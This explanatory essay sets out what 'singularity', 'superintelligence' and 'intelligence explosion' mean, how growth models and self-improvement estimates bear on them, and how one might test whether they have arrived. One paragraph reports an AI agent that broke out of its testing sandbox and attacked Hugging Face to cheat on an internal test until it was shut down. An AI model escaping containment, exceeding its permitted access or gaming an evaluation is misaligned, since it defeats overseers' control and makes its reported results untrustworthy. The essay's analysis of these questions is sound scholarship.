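# What "singularity", "superintelligence" and "all-powerful" AI mean, and how one would tell whether they had been reached

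## What the words mean and where they came from

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced the arrival of superintelligence in a post, which Lichtenberg quoted in the title of *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026).

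Both words are decades old, and neither has a settled meaning. Reporters explained Altman's remark differently. Quiroz-Gutierrez described the singularity as the point at which AI surpasses humans. A day later, Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, described it as the point at which AI can improve itself. A system could pass one of these thresholds without passing the other, so Altman may have been right under only one definition.

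### Four different things

**Superintelligence** is a property of an AI system that far exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. **Recursive self-improvement** is a process in which AI does the research that makes better AI. If each round comes faster or goes further than the last, the process becomes an **intelligence explosion**. The **singularity** is a supposed turning point in history brought about by technology. **All-powerful** describes how much of the world something can control. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) notes that discussions of superintelligence include speculation about omniscient beings and have "clear religious undertones". Omniscience, however, is unlimited knowledge rather than unlimited power.

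Any of the four could occur without the others. Suppose engineers, with no help from AI, build a machine that outdoes every living scientist, lawyer and novelist, then lock it in a vault with no network connection and ignore its answers. The machine is superintelligent, but no AI improved it, history goes on as before, and it controls nothing. Whether anyone could keep it in the vault is disputed. Superintelligence also need not come from AI research. The Alignment Forum, a site where AI safety researchers publish, lists simulating a scanned human brain, brain-computer interfaces and genetic engineering as other routes.

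AI could also improve itself without causing an intelligence explosion or becoming superintelligent. A system might make its successor 5 percent better, the next two gains might be 2 percent and 1 percent, and progress might level off well below the ability of a competent person. The introductory site AISafety.info allows for self-improvement that is gradual, at least at the start. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* also considers the case in which AI's software improvements are too weak to drive an explosion without better chips.

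A singularity, in the sense of accelerating growth, could happen without superintelligence. Human engineers could use cheap energy, new medicine and ordinary automation to speed up change until each decade was unrecognisable to people who grew up in the one before. An AI could also be powerful without being very intelligent, for example if a government connected a mediocre program to its electricity grid, payment system and missiles, and then dismantled the manual controls.

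Wang distinguishes some of these ideas in his post. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes him as finding it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", and "equally hard" with a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The first is a process and the second a property, and he treats them as separate dangers. He then objects to a "handover" of society to AI. This concerns control, which people could hand over whether or not the AI was superintelligent.

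The four may still be connected in practice. Most writers who expect one expect others to follow, and much of the dispute is about those links.

### The history of the terms

The idea of a machine that improves itself is older than the electronic computer. In 1847 R. Thornton, the editor of the *Primitive Expounder*, worried that calculating machines might one day "think of a plan to remedy all their own defects". *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) lists him first. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, thought that once machines had begun to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

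The use of "singularity" for a turning point in human history goes back to a long memoir of the mathematician John von Neumann, which his friend Stanisław Ulam published a year after von Neumann's death in 1957. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958) describes a conversation about the acceleration of technology and the changes in human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, as 1/x does when x is zero. Ulam summarized the conversation in one sentence, in his own words rather than von Neumann's. That sentence does not mention intelligent machines, although von Neumann had spent part of his last years on a theory of automata.

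*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion"; he never called any of this a singularity. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Müller includes that proviso, but Danaylov quotes the passage without it, which makes it sound more optimistic. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the year 2000.

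Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied Ulam's word to the arrival of Good's machine. He did this first in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, where he compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole, and then at greater length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. The paper predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years, and Vinge added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes: AI, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces that join people to computers so closely that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the human brain. Vinge recognised that his meaning differed from the original one. Von Neumann, he wrote, appeared to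 be thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity".

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, brought the word to a mass audience in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*, and moved its meaning back towards Ulam's. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*, the book's first chapter, describes the singularity as a period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would stay finite and would only "appear to rupture the fabric of human history". He also wrote, "We are now in the early stages of this transition", so Altman's announcement had a precedent from twenty-one years earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's gradual singularity with an "unmistakable break" in Kurzweil's version, but the chapter describes a smooth curve that people living through it will experience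 as a break.

Unlike Vinge and Kurzweil, who described a time, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a kind of mind. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used "superintelligence" for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and left open what it was made of and whether it was conscious. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted by Wikipedia, the intellect had to be far above "the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all domains of interest", so the comparison was now with "humans" rather than the best human brains.

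From 2023 "superintelligence" moved from philosophy into company names and missions. That year OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, left to start a company called Safe Superintelligence. Meta put Wang at the centre of its AI work in June 2025, when it invested $14.3 billion in his former company, and he now heads its Superintelligence Labs. In January 2026, Lichtenberg reports, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors to expect a big year for "personal superintelligence". When Altman revived "singularity", researchers who work on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, had largely stopped using the word, according to AISafety.info.

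### Three schools of thought about the singularity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tried to clarify the word "singularity" in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He divided talk of the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates Yudkowsky named |
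|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Intelligence Explosion | Intelligence produces technology; once technology produces greater intelligence, the loop closes | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until superintelligence arrives | Good, Yudkowsky himself |
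| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Predicting a smarter mind takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |

The core claims support one another. Someone who believes that change accelerates will find it easier to believe that machines will one day outthink people and that life would then become very strange. But the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099. If the Event Horizon school is right, nobody can forecast a world run by such minds. If the Intelligence Explosion school is right, progress will be much faster than forecast, because the researchers will no longer be thinking at the speed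 of human neurons. Yudkowsky complained of people who mashed the three schools together into "Singularity paste".

In June 2025 Altman still used the vocabulary of all three schools in his blog post "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that the world was past the event horizon, that the takeoff had started, and that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". Fortune (2025) explained "takeoff" as the moment when AI begins to improve itself, while AISafety.info uses it more broadly for the transition to superintelligence by any means. A reader cannot tell from this vocabulary which strong claim, if any, Altman meant to make.

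Danaylov objects to part of Yudkowsky's scheme because he thinks Vinge belongs as much to the Intelligence Explosion school as to the Event Horizon school. Vinge's essay supports this. It quotes Good's argument with approval, calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity, and says something similar about superhumanity. Yudkowsky's division works better for sorting claims than for sorting people. It is very useful for claims because growth, self-improvement and the failure of prediction each require different evidence.

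### Models, agents and tests

Judging such claims requires a few terms from present-day AI. A **model** is a program that a company trains rather than writes by hand. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the program gives good outputs for the examples it receives. ChatGPT is a product with a model inside it. An **agent** is a model running in software that lets it act, for example by opening files, running code or using the web. It can take in the result of an action and then take another step towards a goal.

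The week before Altman's podcast, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its "sandbox", a closed testing environment, and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test. Some people took this as a sign of the singularity. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, disagreed because the agent was still working on a task people had set and OpenAI was able to shut it down.

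A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. **Artificial general intelligence**, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a person. Definitions differ on which tasks count and which people to compare against. A superintelligence must far exceed people, while AGI only has to match them.

An **operational definition** gives a procedure for deciding whether a term applies. For example, the vague word "feverish" can be defined as "has a temperature above 38 °C on this thermometer", a reading that different people can check and agree on.

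### What a usable definition must state

Yudkowsky concluded that a thesis about the singularity needs, at a minimum, a definition, premises and consequences. He considered an old definition of the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He asked what would follow if that were true and found no answer. Anyone who wants to know whether a threshold has already been reached also needs a definition precise enough to test.

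Chess shows what it takes to tell whether a machine has reached a milestone. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Both sides knew in advance what would count as success. The capability was winning at chess, and the autonomy required was choosing moves throughout each game without a grandmaster's advice. The task scope was only chess, the human baseline was the best player in the world, and the test was a match under tournament rules. If any of these five had been missing, people could have kept arguing about the result. The human baseline mattered, for instance, because computers had already beaten weak club players decades earlier.

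Definitions of superintelligence rarely supply all five. Giella's definition, AI "with intellect beyond human capability", has no task scope, so a pocket calculator satisfies it in arithmetic. Bostrom gave a more complete definition in 1998, with a baseline (the best human brains), a scope (practically every field), and capabilities that include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He did not specify how long the system must be able to work without direction, or describe a test. The omission of autonomy matters because some people use the word for systems that do not act in the world at all, such as Wikipedia's examples of superintelligent language translators and engineering assistants.

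Wang's "1000x smarter" is less exact than its number makes it seem. A multiple needs a unit and a zero point, and there is no agreed scale on which one mind has a thousand times the intelligence of another.

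## The singularity as growth that keeps accelerating

Intelligence has no agreed unit, but population and economic output can be measured, so some writers look for the singularity in those. In this sense, the singularity is the time at which growth that has been speeding up for centuries becomes so fast that the curve of population or output turns almost vertical. Whether a growth curve contains such a point depends on one number in its equation.

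### The equation

Let x be the size of whatever is growing, for example world output, and let t be time in years. The equation is

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

The left side is the amount added per year, and k is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^e, so the exponent e measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size.

When e is 0, the growth rate is k at every size, which is exponential growth. An economy growing at a steady 4 percent doubles about every 17 years, and it becomes enormous but never infinite.

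When e is above 0, a bigger economy grows at a faster percentage rate. The solution is then

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − e·g·t)^(1/e)

where x₀ is the starting size and g the starting growth rate. After 1/(e·g) years the denominator reaches zero and x goes to infinity, which is a singularity in the mathematician's sense. Growth of this kind is **hyperbolic**.

Suppose g is 4 percent and e is 1, so that the growth rate doubles whenever the economy does. The economy then becomes infinitely large after 1/(1 × 0.04) = 25 years. The first doubling takes 12.5 years, the next takes 6.25, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 25 years because 12.5 + 6.25 + 3.125 + … = 25.

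| Years since the start | Size of the economy | Growth rate | Years to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4% | 12.5 |
| 12.5 | 2 | 8% | 6.25 |
| 18.75 | 4 | 16% | 3.13 |
| 21.88 | 8 | 32% | 1.56 |
| 23.44 | 16 | 64% | 0.78 |

With the same start and e at 0.1, the wait is 250 years. The forecast date therefore depends heavily on an exponent that is hard to measure.

No real economy can be infinite, so economists who study the question set a finite threshold. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus set it at growth of 20 percent a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used 30 percent a year for the whole world and called it "explosive growth". The economy in the example passes the first threshold in year 20 and the second less than two years later.

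### What Kurzweil means by 2045

Kurzweil bases his singularity on his "law of accelerating returns", not on this equation. The law describes technologies, above all computing power per dollar, that improve exponentially. For steady exponential growth, e is 0. Kurzweil sometimes draws a "double exponential", in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Both curves are finite on every date.

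Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity is the year in which a growth curve crosses a level he chose. In *The Singularity Is Near* he estimated that all human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second, and he projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, the capacity added each year would be a billion times that of all the human brains of 2005. Kurzweil thought that change was large enough to be called the singularity. A threshold of a million times would have given an earlier date, and the curve is smooth, so neither year would stand out on it.

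The same caution applies to present-day figures for AI. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. This estimate multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from better chips, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from more efficient algorithms. Ten years at that pace would bring a ten-billionfold increase, but growth at a constant tenfold rate is still exponential. It would become hyperbolic only if the rate kept rising as effective compute grew, as it might if AI sped up AI research. Genewein and colleagues note that people now use "singularity" for any very rapid takeoff, even one with no mathematical singularity.

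### Fitting the curve to history

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that e was very close to 1. The fitted curve reached infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. They chose the exact day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. That date has now passed, and the world population is a little over eight billion.

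Von Foerster's paper was more accurate than this makes it sound. When population follows a hyperbola with e at 1, 1 divided by population falls in a straight line towards zero. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plotted that number with data up to 2023. Between about 1800 and 2000 the points lie almost on a straight line, which would reach zero in 2030. Before 1700, however, the line was about a quarter as steep, and after 2000 the points bend away from zero. The law that von Foerster thought had held for two thousand years held for about three hundred, a period Yakovenko connects with fossil fuels. Yakovenko fits a new curve to the bend and predicts that population will peak in 2030 at 8.2 billion. United Nations demographers, who project births and deaths country by country, expect a peak of more than ten billion in the 2080s, and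 their method seems safer.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied a mechanism for accelerating growth, which a fitted curve does not provide. An invention takes the same effort to create whether ten people use it or ten million. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. For most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones, because population grew until it reached the limit of the food supply. Together, these imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is the equation above with e equal to 1.

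Kremer tested this on population estimates from 125,000 people a million years ago to 5.3 billion in 1990. Each additional billion people went with about half a percentage point more population growth per year. He also used a natural experiment that began around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another. If more people means more inventions, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500, the four regions' levels of technology ranked in exactly the order of their land area, with the Tasmanians lacking even the boomerang and the bone needle. Chance alone would produce that ranking once in 24 times. However, four regions are a tiny sample, and the Old World also had more plants and animals worth domesticating.

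Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, instead explained 54 estimates of world output, going back two million years, as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. In the version he preferred, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it is moving towards doubling every 6.3 years under industry. This model missed the data by 1.7 percent on average, whereas the best hyperbola missed by 10 percent and predicted infinite output in 2004. If another jump of similar size occurred, output would double every one to three weeks. Output would remain finite, but such an economy would pass Nordhaus's threshold within days.

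Hanson's model fits better than a hyperbola partly because it has more adjustable numbers. His forecast is less well supported than the fit, because it extrapolates from three earlier jumps, one of which is the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human hunting bands. The same method gave 1976 and 1996 as possible dates for the next jump.

The most elaborate fit is in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) by David Roodman, who worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Roodman used world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention could affect all later growth. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, it also gives an even chance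 that world growth will reach 30 percent a year by 2043. The model puts the probability that output never explodes at 1 in 10^69. That last figure is not credible, because it assumes that the model has the right form, and Roodman himself showed where the model goes wrong. He fitted it only to data before a given date and compared its forecast with what followed. The economies of 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all far larger than predicted, and growth since 1990 has been slower than predicted. If Hanson were right that growth comes in separate modes, one would expect errors to run in the same direction for decades.

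### Objections to the forecasts

The ancient data are very poor. Estimates of world output before 1800 are largely estimates of population multiplied by a subsistence income, so Roodman's early figures are hardly independent of the population record. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates Kremer used, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Kremer argued that random errors would tend to hide his pattern. If a historian undercounts the population in one century, growth into the next looks too fast, and a small population appears to go with rapid growth. Kremer found the reverse. He also got similar results from three rival sets of estimates. The acceleration is hard to doubt. Population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.07 percent between the years 1 and 1600, and by 2 percent in the 1960s. But the data are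 too rough to determine the value of e, or to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps.

The recent slowdown is a more serious problem. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since halved. Output per person in the richest countries has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years, as Davidson acknowledges. Kremer's model allows for this because people above a certain income have fewer children, so extra output stops producing extra inventors and the feedback loop ends. A commenter on a forum copy of Roodman's article thought this settled the matter, because models of early growth usually stop working at some point.

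Davidson answers that AI could restore the feedback loop between output and the number of workers. If ideas get harder to find, steady progress requires ever more researchers. Growth would then be steady while the number of researchers grows steadily, as it has in modern times, so the past 150 years need not count against the theory. If machines can do everyone's work, including research, an economy can use its output to build more workers. Davidson reports that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively. The slowdown is therefore compatible with the forecast of an explosion, and the disagreement is mainly about how completely AI can replace people.

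Even complete replacement might not be enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that a small change in one assumption reverses the conclusion of these forecasts. If machines do all the work, output depends on the stock of capital raised to some power α. When a fixed share of output goes into new capital, the stock follows the equation at the start of this section, with α in place of 1+e. If α is slightly below 1, growth gradually slows. If α is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is above 1, the stock heads for infinity.

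Roodman uses a simple example to show why one might expect α to be above 1. Doubling every factory and every worker is like adding a second copy of the world economy, so output should double. If the richer world also pays for enough research to double the productivity of everything it has, output quadruples. The weak point in this argument is that nobody can also double the Earth's land, ores and sunlight. When Roodman added to his model a stock of natural resources that production uses up, output exploded and then collapsed.

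Finite resources rule out infinite growth, as most writers on both sides accept. Genewein and colleagues expect that obstacles will slow growth well before a singularity, bending the curve into an S, but say nobody yet knows when this would happen to AI research. Roodman regards the infinity as a sign that the model fails outside a certain range, as Newton's physics does near the speed of light. The economy could still grow many times larger before the curve bends, and the early part of an S looks much like the early part of a hyperbola.

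### Economic tests of an approaching singularity

Nordhaus asked what economic statistics would show if a singularity were approaching. He argued that cheaper computing does not automatically affect the whole economy, because people also need things like food, and production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect depends on the **elasticity of substitution**, which measures how readily firms swap one input for another as relative prices change. If it is above 1, firms spend a larger share of their budgets on computing as it gets cheaper, and the fastest-improving input comes to dominate production. If it is below 1, that share shrinks and the slow-improving inputs limit overall growth.

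In one simulation, Nordhaus held labour constant, let the productivity of capital improve by 10 percent a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth stayed moderate for decades, then rose beyond the range of his chart after about 70 years. In the limiting case, output follows a double exponential, so the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. This is one reason his 20 percent growth threshold is more useful than waiting for output to become infinite.

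He then applied six tests to American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | The elasticity between labour and capital is above 1 | Ambiguous: it is close to 1 |
| Productivity | Productivity growth keeps rising | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income | The share rises towards 100% | Positive: up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
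| Capital per unit of output | The ratio rises faster and faster | Negative: it has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Computers, software and the like come to dominate | Positive, but more than a century from dominance |
| Hidden progress | Productivity jumps in industries that use computers, even if statistics miss the improvement in the computers | Negative: no broad jump |

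Another test was whether consumers spent a growing share of their income on the goods whose prices fell fastest, which would let those sectors raise overall growth. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, spending instead shifted away from those goods, though this slowed growth by only about 0.1 percent a year.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital receives about 80 percent of income. At the recent pace, capital's share in the United States would reach that level around 2100.

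Figures for the third quarter of 2026 bear on his threshold and two of his tests. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026) reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, by the government's revised estimate of November 2026. Business investment driven by AI was one reason for the upward revision. Growth of 4.3 percent is fast for a rich country but far below 20 percent, and the United States also grew by more than 4 percent a year in the late 1990s. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that output per hour outside farming was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. This is close to the average since the late 1940s and at the low end of the range over the past two years, so the productivity test is still not met.

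Labour's share of income has moved in the direction the theory predicts. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which puts the year on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929. The remaining 50.4 percent is not a pure measure of capital's share, because it includes depreciation, some taxes and the income of the self-employed. Even if all of it went to capital, capital's share would take about sixty years to reach 80 percent at half a point a year. A falling labour share also has many possible causes. In Nordhaus's simulation wages grow faster and faster even as workers' share shrinks, so a falling share without a surge in output and wages is weak evidence of an approaching singularity.

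One weakness of the tests is that Nordhaus extends slow trends in straight lines, while the hypothesis is that the trends will not stay straight. In the example with infinity after 25 years, growth rises only from 4 to 5 percent in the first five years, which a statistician could easily mistake for a few good years. One commenter in a forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, accepted the results as evidence against a singularity soon but noted that they rest on a small amount of fairly short-term data. The tests can show that an explosion is not already under way, but they are much less able to rule out one that begins when machines learn to do work they could not do before.

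Investment in AI may give an earlier signal. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua (2026) in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. That is an annual rate of about 1.5 percent of American output, though Nvidia sells all over the world. Six more doublings would bring its sales close to current American output. Hanson observed that a sector growing much faster than the economy around it almost always slows down as the size of that economy limits it, and that very rarely the economy speeds up to match the sector. If chip sales keep doubling every year, one of the two has to happen by the early 2030s.

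## The singularity as AI that improves AI

In the sense of AI that improves AI, the singularity is an intelligence explosion. Google DeepMind's report lists recursive improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The argument for an intelligence explosion is more than sixty years old, and economists have since reduced much of it to a single ratio that they can try to measure. If the explosion began inside AI companies, it might not show up in national statistics for years.

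### Good's argument

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once a machine is "good enough", people can put it to work designing a better one, and that an explosion "will clearly occur" at that point. Step by step, the argument he made of this in 1965 runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
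3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Step 3 follows from the first two, but it doesn't follow that the machine could design a better machine than itself. It should be able to if it designs better than all the people who built it working together. However, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* compares the machine with only one person, "however clever", and no single person designs a modern computer. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still be a worse designer than the company of several thousand engineers that built it.

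Step 4 has a bigger gap. An explosion requires that the improvements do not shrink from one round to the next, and Good gave no reason to expect this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's word "unquestionably" for this reason. There may be no explosion if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of something else it needs, such as computing power.

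### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill the gap. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
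3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. His argument would hold even if the intelligence explosion took thirty years, so it supports a much weaker claim than a sudden takeoff.

Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. If they train it, they can probably train a better one with a better algorithm or more computing power. Chalmers called methods that can be improved in this way extendible. Having a child also produces a human-level intelligence, but parents cannot adjust that method to produce an intelligence greater than any human's.

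Premise 3 depends on the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis. Suppose a system is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers and can therefore build one 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 25 such generations, intelligence has grown about elevenfold. Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference between their abilities was fairly small on the scale of possible minds, but Turing helped to invent the computer. This single example from one end of the scale is weak evidence about whether the thousandth improvement is as easy as the first.

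Every premise also includes the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones, such as a nuclear war, a ban on AI research, or a machine that has no motivation to build its successor. These exceptions make the argument more plausible but harder to test, because if a century passed without AI++, a defeater might be the reason. Diminishing returns would instead make the proportionality thesis false. Chalmers thought denying this thesis was the most promising way to resist the argument. When he replied in 2012 to 26 commentaries on the paper, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

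The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained in an article for the IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers would not say what AI, AI+ and AI++ meant. Chalmers's paper does define them, but the definitions rely on a scale of intelligence that nobody has supplied. Chalmers avoids this problem by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". He considers any ability G for which having more G makes a system better at creating systems with still more G. If the returns do not diminish, G will explode, whether or not it deserves to be called intelligence. This leaves open whether the abilities people care about would increase along with G.

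Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible "narrow" acceleration, in which AI becomes extremely good at making training algorithms more efficient while its other abilities improve at the old pace. Algorithms are easy to practise on because a computer can score each attempt within hours, whereas a doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked.

### When the loop speeds up

The proportionality thesis has a modern replacement that researchers can estimate. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given result, so that A doubles when the same result takes half the computing. Let L be the amount of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

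dA/dt = L^a · A^(1−b)

The exponent a measures the return to more research effort, and is usually below 1 because added researchers duplicate some of the work others are doing. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, L^a · A^(−b).

While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, L is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(a−b), which is the earlier equation for accelerating growth with e = a−b. Progress speeds up only if a is larger than b, that is, if the ratio r = a/b is above 1.

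The table shows what would happen if software efficiency is already tripling every year when AI takes over the research. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| a | b | r | Change in growth rate per doubling | Growth rate after ten doublings | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −7% | Half | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | None | Unchanged | 6.3 |
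| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | +7% | Double | 4.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | +41% | 32 times | 1.8 |

An r slightly above 1 therefore gives a slow explosion, at least at first. If r is 1.2, software has to become a thousand times as efficient before the pace doubles.

### Estimates of r

When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be tripling every year, which puts r at 1, exactly on the boundary. But r is very sensitive to the data. One estimate they list, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, has efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year, which would put r at 0.8. Another, for the whole process of building a model, has efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would put r at 2.1.

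In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated r for older kinds of software and found about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes from the available evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Combining this range with guesses about how much automation would speed up research at the start and how far software is from its physical limits, they estimated a 60 percent chance that an explosion would pack more than three years of progress into one year.

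That range runs from a loop that dies away quickly to one that explodes within months, so the 60 percent reflects its authors' judgment more than any measurement. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* criticizes the whole literature on similar grounds, arguing that the data are weak, the models leave out important factors, and only purpose-built experiments are likely to settle the question.

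Cunningham and colleagues also estimated the loop's current strength, with people still in it. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of training algorithms raises a model's score on Epoch's index of general ability by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, which means each point would have to raise it by 15 percent. Judging by what engineers report about their own productivity, each point has raised it by around 9 percent since coding agents appeared, so doubling efficiency increases research effort by only about 50 percent. The calculation is very rough, and the 9 percent figure seems to be rising.

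### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad makes the most sustained philosophical attack on the idea in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He breaks the hypothesis into three parts: the general intelligence of artificial agents is the quantity that grows, its growth accelerates, and the acceleration leads to a discontinuity in human history. He argues that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that there are good reasons to expect the opposite.

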